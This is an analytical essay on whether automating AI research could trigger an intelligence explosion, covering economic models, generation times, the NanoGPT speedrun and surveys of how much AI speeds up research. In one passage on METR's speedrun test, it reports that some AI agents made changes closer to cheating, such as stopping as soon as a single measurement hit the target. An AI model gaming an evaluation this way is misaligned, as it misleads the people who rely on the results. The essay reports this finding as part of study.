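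$$F = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *E* is experimental compute, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still *r* > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes (1 − γ)*r* > 1, which is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many automated researchers there are. An explosion is then possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

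The ceiling on research effort can still be high. If the two inputs start equal and have equal weights, unlimited labour can only double research effort when σ is 0.5, but can raise it sixteenfold when σ is 0.8. Research would eventually slow down in both cases, but a sixteenfold increase might give a leader a large advantage first.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff and the two are good substitutes, a company should switch heavily to compute. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

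Their second version uses the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models as the input, instead of raw compute. Those models grew so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay, even as the price of each operation fell. Companies kept paying for the experiments, as they would if the experiments were indispensable. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

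Neither result is robust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In the first estimate, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated compute prices. That is below the threshold of 1, but close enough that the difference could be chance.

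Ho and Whitfill also consider the middle case, where σ is 1. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort, so automating labour improves only the remaining third. An explosion would then require a return to research above 3, and all their central estimates are below that.

Forethought replies that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if researchers want to test ideas on models of a fixed capability, but not if they need experiments near the size of the latest model. Developers use the efficiency gains to make that model better, not to train it with less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run only as many full-sized trials as before. A better reply is that automated researchers may learn to predict large-scale results from smaller experiments more accurately than people do. If people need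 trials at one hundredth of full size, and automated researchers can learn as much from trials at one thousandth, they can run ten times as many useful trials on the same chips.

Past spending by four companies is unlikely to settle the question. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. They also want tests of how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options, such as using AI instead of human labour in the experiment. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

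### Methods that need larger computers

Fixed compute might also stop progress in another way. As the experiments on the transformer suggest, some of the best methods show most of their benefit only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *C* is capability and *T* is training compute. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* again to 1,000 does nothing, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to use the better methods. Automated researchers could make one discovery after another without improving the next model.

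Past progress looks very slow if only methods that help equally at every scale count. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools covers only these methods and puts their growth at about 9% a year. Using that estimate alone would reduce the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.1.

This is probably too pessimistic, because developers look for methods they can use. Their computing power grew every year, so they had good reason to seek ideas that work at large scale and little reason to seek ones that make the most of small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware might search in a different direction, much as university groups with few chips already do. We can't tell from past data how much it would find there.

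### Several loops at once

Better models bring an AI company revenue and investment, which it spends on more chips and data that help it make still better models. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek derive a condition for AI progress to accelerate when several such loops feed one another.

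As Cunningham and colleagues present it, the method begins with a table of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1% rise in one quantity increases the pace at which another quantity grows. Take invented numbers for efficiency and chips:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row means that a 1% rise in efficiency makes new efficiency gains arrive 0.8% faster, and a 1% rise in the chip stock makes them arrive 0.3% faster. The bottom row is the same for new chips. Neither quantity could keep accelerating on its own, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both rise by 1%, the pace of each rises by 0.8% + 0.3%, or 1.1%. That is more than the 1% rise in the quantities themselves, so growth speeds up.

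The number 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, which describes how the system behaves once its parts grow in step. A system's acceleration sustains itself when its dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. An estimate based only on software can therefore miss an acceleration that software and investment would produce together.

Buying chips takes much longer than changing code, and companies can't always build the data centres they plan. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If a leader's advantage depends on the investment loop, followers have more time to respond than they would in an explosion driven by software alone.

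Feedback loops can also weaken as they run. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that step's compute to almost nothing, overall efficiency at most doubles, and further progress depends on people improving the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to improve some parts of training much faster than others, particularly where it can check the results easily.

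### A calibration with current figures

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to check whether AI progress is already sustaining itself. They did not assume that AI can do all the research. Instead, they asked how much research effort each gain in capability adds. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

$$r \times u \times p > 1$$

Here *u* is the proportional rise in research effort when AI models gain one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The last number, *p*, converts efficiency into index points. Epoch AI's data suggest that *p* is about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

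For the return to research, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research inputs do too. This makes *r* equal to ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The condition is then

$$u > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

So each index point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic would meet the condition if Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

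The observed figure seems to be lower. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

$$u = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

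or about 9% a point. Put another way, research productivity doubled once every 8 points, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration needs it to double every 4.5.

Cunningham and colleagues outline another way to estimate *u*, using rough figures for how many extra copies of a model are worth as much as one better model. On those figures, one index point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. This gain applies only to the part of the research budget spent on running copies, so a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on them to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes this share, and the 15% to 30% range is based on old figures.

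### Replacing one number

The verdict depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. Anson Ho's best guess, tenfold a year across all of training, would make the return to research ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. If everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to

$$u > \frac{1}{2.1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.07$$

The observed 9% is now above the threshold, so the same calculation says that AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration.

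| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research, *r* | Gain needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9.4% | Not quite |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7.3% | Yes |

The answer changes at growth of about sevenfold a year, well within the range of current estimates.

But everything else probably doesn't stay the same. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and *p* is 6.5, better methods alone should add 15 points a year to the index. The frontier has gained only about 14 points a year since September 2024, and some of that must have come from growth in training compute. Threefold annual growth in efficiency fits much better, because it would add about 7 points a year and compute growth could account for the other half.

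The two inputs are linked, because efficiency growth is estimated as a remainder, so a lower *p* gives a higher estimate. Their product is the number of points that better methods add each year. If better methods supplied half of the 14 points, the threshold would be 16%. Even if they supplied all 14, it would be 8%, just below the observed 9%. Raising efficiency growth to tenfold while leaving *p* at 6.5 therefore makes the case for acceleration look stronger than it is, unless much of the tenfold gain is in abilities that the index misses.

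Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left coding inference out because they thought it was still a small part of total research spending. Even with tenfold efficiency growth, the answer goes back to "no" if inputs grew by more than about 3.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI's compute spending alone.

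The fourfold productivity gain is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate and because people's own tasks are only part of AI research. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4%, which is too little at any of the growth rates in the table.

The 9% figure may also be too low for today's models, because it is an average over 16 points and AI has probably become more useful to researchers with each recent gain. If the whole fourfold increase came in the last 8 points, each of those points added about 17%, which is above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They would like companies to measure it by running randomised trials of how much extra capability adds to productivity. A trial comparing staff who use Opus 4.7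 with staff who use Opus 4.8 would directly test the 15% figure, though it would need many participants to detect a difference that small.

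## Whether one round of improvement could take hours or seconds

In the growth equation behind the return to research, every gain in efficiency counts as extra research staff as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, AI systems have to test the gain, train or modify a model with it, and check the result before that model can work on the next gain. The generation time is the length of this whole round. A follower four months behind is two rounds behind if a round takes two months, but nearly 3,000 rounds behind if it takes an hour.

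### The case for extreme speed

Yudkowsky expects that AI could leap ahead within weeks or hours, and his reasoning starts from the speed of electronics. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the circuits in a chip switch billions of times a second. A mind that thought a million times as fast as a person would do a year of human thinking in about 31 seconds. It wouldn't need sleep, and its owner could copy it onto every available computer as soon as it worked. It could also improve its own code without waiting for new hardware.

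Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the subject recounts a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which is quoted in a critic's blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Yudkowsky asked about Kurzweil's graph of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the computing power a given sum buys. The graph showed a single smooth trend from a $1,000 computer as powerful as one human brain to a $1,000 computer a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky found this odd. Human engineers set the pace early in the trend, so he wondered why it would stay the same once the engineers were machines with a billion times the computing power.

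In *New report*, an outline of the same work, Yudkowsky distinguishes faster thought from more thought. A million copies of a researcher can examine a million ideas at once, but they help little with a thousand steps that each need the result of the one before. A faster researcher finishes both kinds of work sooner. Today's language models mostly provide more thought. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the compute needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. That is roughly four times the speed of ordinary speech, far short of a million times. Although a chip may switch billions of times a second, a large model needs billions of operations for every word.

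Not everyone who expects an explosion commits to a timescale of hours. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write only that human-level AI would lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond human abilities. The first detailed mathematical version worked in years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists that grows as people buy machines able to do the same work. Let *c* be the size of the community, with its size before the purchases begin set to 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending:

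$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = kc$$

In the first equation, the same spending adds more artificial scientists as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff chose *k* so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once machines have doubled the community, the next halving would take two years if the community stayed that size, but it keeps growing. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community's capacity at the starting price, *c* reaches infinity after 11.1 years. With ten times that spending, it takes 4.6 years.

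Ord gives a simpler version of the model that leaves out money and assumes AI does all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed makes the AI work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and noted that cheaper computing had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He did think a hundredfold larger scientific community was very likely within those 11 years. His equations produce hour-long halvings only in the last three hours before the infinity, when the community is about 35,000 times its original size. The equations are least trustworthy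 at this point, since somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips every hour.

### Generation time and doubling time

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* asks what happens to such models when improvement comes in separate rounds. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Their generation times differ, and Ord shows that this matters. If a round takes time *T* and multiplies the measured quantity by *m*, the doubling time is

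$$D = \frac{T}{\log_2 m}$$

*D* can therefore fall if rounds get shorter or if each round brings a bigger gain. For efficiency to double every hour on average, a round that takes a day would have to multiply it by 2²⁴, or about 17 million, and a round that takes a month would have to multiply it by 2⁷³⁰, a number with 220 digits. So it is hard to imagine efficiency doubling every hour unless rounds take only hours.

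Ord then proves a theorem about growth that becomes infinite by a definite date. It happens if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time while the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity, and it can't happen otherwise. Suppose the first round takes a month and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The total time, in months, is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

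so infinitely many rounds fit into two months. Even if each round adds just one point to capability, capability passes every level before the two months are up.

Now let the second round take half a month, the third a third of a month, the fourth a quarter, and so on:

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$$

These rounds also shrink towards zero, but their total length still grows past any limit, because the third and fourth terms add up to more than a half, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. Only a finite number of rounds therefore fit before any given date. Capability is still finite on that date however much each round adds, even if each round multiplies the current level *A* by 2^*A*.

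If rounds have any minimum length, infinite growth is impossible. The usual growth equation has no rounds, so it gives an infinity whenever the return to research is above 1. Growth can also keep accelerating without becoming infinite. In one of Ord's examples, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, growth speeds up forever, but capability is finite at every date. An outsider who sees growth speeding up therefore can't tell whether it is heading towards infinity. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for training by trial and error on checkable problems.

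The theorem is less useful for deciding whether rounds could take an hour. In the second series, which never produces an infinity, the 730th round takes one hour and comes after only about seven months. A rival would find it about as hard to keep up with either series. In practice, the pace depends on the shortest time in which a developer can complete a useful round.

Ord thinks there is a minimum time a round can take, and describes how growth would go if each round raised capability by the same proportion. Capability would first grow at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over more of the work and rounds got shorter. Once rounds reached their minimum length, growth would settle at a steady exponential rate, much faster than before. For example, if the minimum were a week and each round doubled capability, capability could not double faster than once a week. Growth would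 later level off as the possible improvements ran out.

### What has to happen in a round

How long one round of improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates seconds to redesign a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement are also the most limited. An AI agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold might make real gains at first, but Ord expects them to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same.

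Changing the model usually means training it, which can take months. More chips can shorten this only up to a point, because training is a long sequence of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last, and the chips have to exchange data along the way.

Forethought answers that developers can use better algorithms to shorten training. In its example, a training run takes two months and algorithmic efficiency then rises 30-fold. The developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 10 to make a better model. Forethought argues that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, runs could eventually approach zero length, so the need to retrain would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

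After seven steps in this example, a run takes about 40 minutes, and all the training so far has taken only three months. But getting there requires seven 30-fold algorithmic gains, or about 22 billion-fold in total. Shorter runs and better models draw on the same limited supply of these gains. If the developer used every gain to shorten training, a total of about 1,500-fold would cut a two-month run to an hour, but its models wouldn't improve. Ord's theorem also shows that making runs "somewhat shorter" isn't always enough to produce an infinity, and he expects training time to reach a minimum before then.

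Developers also choose how long to train. When progress is slow, a long run is a good use of chips. If methods improved every week, a three-month run would produce a model that was out of date before it was finished, so a developer would probably settle for shorter runs and smaller gains. It could also avoid full retraining by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further for a shorter time), building better scaffolds or changing parts of the model directly. Forethought thinks progress might continue this way, which seems plausible for a while but much less so over dozens of doublings.

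Experiments take time as well. Suppose a line of research needs ten experiments, each lasting a day, and researchers choose each one after seeing the last result. The work takes ten days, however many AI researchers think about it between experiments. If there are only two possible choices at each stage, a developer could run all the branches at once and finish in a day, but it would need enough chips for at least 1,023 simultaneous experiments. As the number of stages grows, a fixed stock of chips quickly becomes too small for this.

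AI researchers could make experiments shorter, for example by finding mistakes before a run starts and stopping the run once the answer is clear. They might also rely more on small models. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. An experiment that takes a day would take under two minutes at a thousandth of the size. But small trials can mislead, and a developer that skips the large trial won't discover the error until the final training run.

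The company then has to check the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code. Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer, which can help. Other checks are harder to speed up. A developer that wants to know how an agent behaves over a week of work has to let it work for a week or trust a shorter test. Rounds of improvement that change only software can continue without new chips, but any round that includes new hardware has to wait for chip factories and power supplies, which Anthropic lists as possible limits on progress.

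Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the combined effect of these steps. If step *i* takes up a share *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}$$

In a hypothetical 100-day round of improvement, AI makes coding and analysis 1,000 times as fast and experiments and testing ten times as fast, but doesn't shorten training.

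| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and analysis | 30 days | 43 minutes |
| Experiments | 20 days | 2 days |
| Training | 40 days | 40 days |
| Testing and review | 10 days | 1 day |
| Whole round | 100 days | 43 days |

The round becomes only 2.3 times as fast, and making the coding a million times as fast would save less than another hour. The whole round can take an hour only if all the steps on the critical path together take no more than that, including training, which now takes 960 hours.

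The steps can overlap. A company can develop its next model while the current one trains, so it can release models more often than once per round. But an improvement still has to go through the whole sequence before it can help find the next one.

### What short loops have achieved

The NanoGPT speedrun is a useful test because almost nothing in it takes long. It is a public contest to train a small, 124-million-weight language model to a set accuracy at predicting text in the least time. Contestants all use the same kind of eight-chip machine and can change nearly anything about the training recipe. METR (2026) counts 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. Over that period, training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup.

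This works out to an average doubling time of about four and a half months, similar to the faster estimates for the whole field. But since January 2025 contestants have cut the training time by 57%, so speed has been doubling roughly once a year, even though a full training run takes less than three minutes. One of the two leading contributors METR interviewed explained that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

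The early progress was faster partly because contestants could borrow existing ideas. In a separate note on the contest, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where the idea came from. Ideas imported from papers and software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. METR roughly estimates that an original change also took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as a copied one. An AI developer far ahead of everyone else would have no one to borrow ideas from.

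The contest shows how quickly improvements come when trials are short and most of the researchers are human. It isn't a loop in which AI improves itself, because the small model can't do research. AI could speed up the improvements by supplying ideas faster, and METR tested this in July 2026. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, up to five days, and 32 chips for their experiments. They started from record 78, which trains the small model in about 86 seconds.

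GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. If Opus 4.8 could repeat its gain every five days, training speed would double in nearly eight months. This estimate is optimistic, because METR found that a model gains less from each extra dollar as it spends more.

METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, which costs roughly $2,500. On this basis, the models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The horizons are sensitive to the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% speedup by a human costs $1,000 instead, Opus 4.8's horizon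 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The size of the agents' gains doesn't depend on this assumption, and by either measure the gains are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". One exception was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the chips, an idea it found by timing each training step. Some other changes were closer to cheating, such as stopping as soon as a single measurement reached the target.

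Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training code, and running each once takes more than 15 hours on a single eight-chip machine, however quickly the model produces them. Checking whether a variant is a real improvement requires repeated runs, because training times and scores vary by chance. METR ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, which takes nearly an hour on one machine. Smaller gains take longer to confirm, since detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs.

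METR thinks its agents used their chips inefficiently, so better software could cut the cost. The test covered only AI working alone, and people working with AI might do better. The models it tested are also already old by the field's standards. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The results are decent evidence that AI models from the first half of 2026 could not drive rapid progress on a well-optimised problem by themselves, but much weaker evidence about later models.

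Anthropic reports a much larger improvement from another short loop. It gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

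A 52-fold gain is nearly six doublings in one task, but Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup, because its size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In the NanoGPT contest, dozens of people had already found the easy gains before METR's agents began, and a leading developer's main training code is probably in a similar state. Anthropic's task is better evidence that AI can clean up neglected code very quickly, which is valuable to any company but can only be done once for the same code.

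Anthropic also had people set the goal and scoring rules for a problem in AI safety, then let Claude agents choose their own experiments. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the starting score and the estimated best possible score. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents could run experiments quickly because each trial was small and scored automatically, while the final test was neither small nor automatically scored.

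### What hour-long doublings would require

Suppose none of these steps set a floor, and AI systems could put each improvement to work immediately. Hour-long doublings would still require a great deal of progress first. In the growth equation with fully automated research and fixed chips, research speeds up in proportion to *A*^(λ−β). A month has about 730 hours, so if efficiency first doubles in a month, it has to rise by a factor of

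$$730^{1/(\lambda-\beta)}$$

before it doubles in an hour. With β at 0.5, a return to research of 2 means that λ is 1 and the exponent is 2. A return of 1.2 means that λ is 0.6 and the exponent is 10.

| Doubling time reached | Rise in efficiency needed if *r* = 2 | Rise in efficiency needed if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 19-fold | 2 × 10⁶ |
| One day | 900-fold | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| One hour | 5 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
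| One second | 7 × 10¹² | 10⁶⁴ |

At *r* = 2, it takes 19 doublings and less than four months for the doubling time to fall to an hour. The total gain is what the field would achieve in 12 years if efficiency kept tripling every year. At *r* = 1.2, it takes 95 doublings and about 15 months, and the gain equals 60 years of tripling.

The figure for *r* = 1.2 is impossible for any model that exists today. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If training an equally good model became 4 × 10²⁸ times more efficient, it would take a ten-thousandth of a single operation. A gain that large could only be measured against how old methods would have performed at levels they never reached, and it is hard to say what that comparison would mean in practice. So if the return to research is only a little above 1, progress accelerates, but the possible improvements almost certainly run out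 long before doublings take an hour.

The figure for *r* = 2 isn't impossible in the same way. It would mean training a model as good as R1 in an afternoon on a single chip. Forethought argues that there is a lot of room for gains, because the first AI able to do all AI research will probably need orders of magnitude more training compute than a human brain uses while growing up. If it needed a million times more, matching the brain's efficiency would provide enough room. But much of the brain's design evolved before any child started learning, so the comparison may overstate what better training methods alone could achieve. Ord lists several limits that might apply earlier, including the best that neural networks can do and a lack of training data on many subjects.

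A return of 2 with β at 0.5 is also a generous case, because λ is then 1, which means that a million automated researchers never duplicate one another's work. If the return is still 2 but λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the required gain rises from 5 × 10⁵ to almost 3 × 10¹¹. An even more generous case sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so that ideas never get harder to find. Research then speeds up in direct proportion to efficiency, and a 730-fold gain is enough. METR found something close to this in the NanoGPT contest, where, as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each 1% speedup took about the same amount of labour. But that covers only one doubling of speed, and METR doubts that the labour needed would stay constant over a wider range.

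A minimum generation time adds to the difficulty. Suppose *r* is 2 and efficiency has already risen 5 × 10⁵-fold, but the automated researchers can switch to a better model only once a week. Until they switch, they work with the same model while further gains get harder to find. The equation then gives about 12 doublings in the week, or one every 14 hours on average, whereas with continuous improvement the doubling time would already have fallen to an hour. If they can switch only once a month, a doubling takes nearly two days on average. These speeds would still be extraordinary, and they may be too high, because the equation allows researchers to find a 3,500-fold gain in a week without first training a model to test whether the earlier parts of it work.

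## Estimates of how fast AI research could become

AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies, so estimates of future speed usually start from how much AI has sped up the work so far. Most of the evidence is self-reported. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent thought AI made them about 3 times as fast. Answers were lower when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times across three versions of the question.

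Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week. That is a large speed-up, but it adds much less value, because the display mattered too little for her to have spent a week on it without AI. METR therefore considers value the better guide to how much AI adds to research, although people find it harder to judge. On one version of the value question, the median respondent estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

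People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that AI slowed down 16 experienced open-source developers who believed it had saved them time. Their estimates were off by 40 percentage points on average. A second experiment late that year found a speed-up of about 6% across the whole sample, but the comparison is biased because developers who rely heavily on AI are often unwilling to work without it. METR (2026) has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay to reduce this problem.

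The survey has similar weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

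Anthropic's staff report larger gains. The fourfold figure used in the calibration of self-sustaining acceleration comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction partly deals with low-value extra tasks, but people can still misjudge how long the work would have taken. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also doubts the fourfold figure. He argues that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten his forecasts, in an essay on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened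 with AGI timelines in 2026?*

Records of work can overstate how much AI speeds it up. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that AI sped up the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, because doing some tasks in a tenth of the time doesn't mean people create ten times as much value.

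In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the index depends on the judgement of Anthropic's own models, which made the ratings. Still, the company did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These results are only indirect evidence of the speed of OpenAI's research, because AI can also help a company with tasks that the test leaves out.

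### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Staff output could rise fourfold while AI progress speeds up much less, because writing code is only one part of research. Researchers also have to decide what is worth doing, and Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

AI is improving at choosing the next step in research, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' recorded sessions just before a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases.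 In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

Even AI that helped equally with all human work would not speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs experimental compute. Suppose labour and compute each have half the weight in research effort, in the case where the elasticity of substitution is 1. Quadrupling labour then doubles research effort:

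$$4^{1/2} = 2$$

If half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from growth in compute, doubling the pace of software research makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. With a weight of one third on labour, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, overall progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast.

Software research would have to go three times as fast to double the overall pace without faster growth in compute. That would take 9 times as much labour if labour has half the weight, and 27 times as much if it has a third. So Anthropic's staff could be right about their fourfold gain even if the company's progress has not doubled.

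### A simulation of fully automated research

Nobody can yet measure how fast research would progress once AI can do all of it. The most detailed attempt to estimate this is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They define full automation as replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. The definition matters because "full automation" could also mean replacing each person with a single AI that works no faster, which would barely change the pace.

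By software they mean every source of AI progress except additional compute, including algorithms, data and the tools around a model. They measure it by its usefulness to research. Software doubles when an improvement helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Compute stays fixed, and software *S* improves according to

$$\dot S = aR^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}$$

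This is the earlier growth equation with research effort *R* split into labour *L* and experimental compute *E*. The exponent α is the weight on labour, and *a* is a constant. AI does all the labour, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*. The return to research is then *r* = αλ/β, which again must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

Software cannot improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling on its improvement. They lower *r* by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Even an explosion that starts with *r* above 1 therefore slows well before software reaches the ceiling.

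| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Return to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more parallel labour, αλ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

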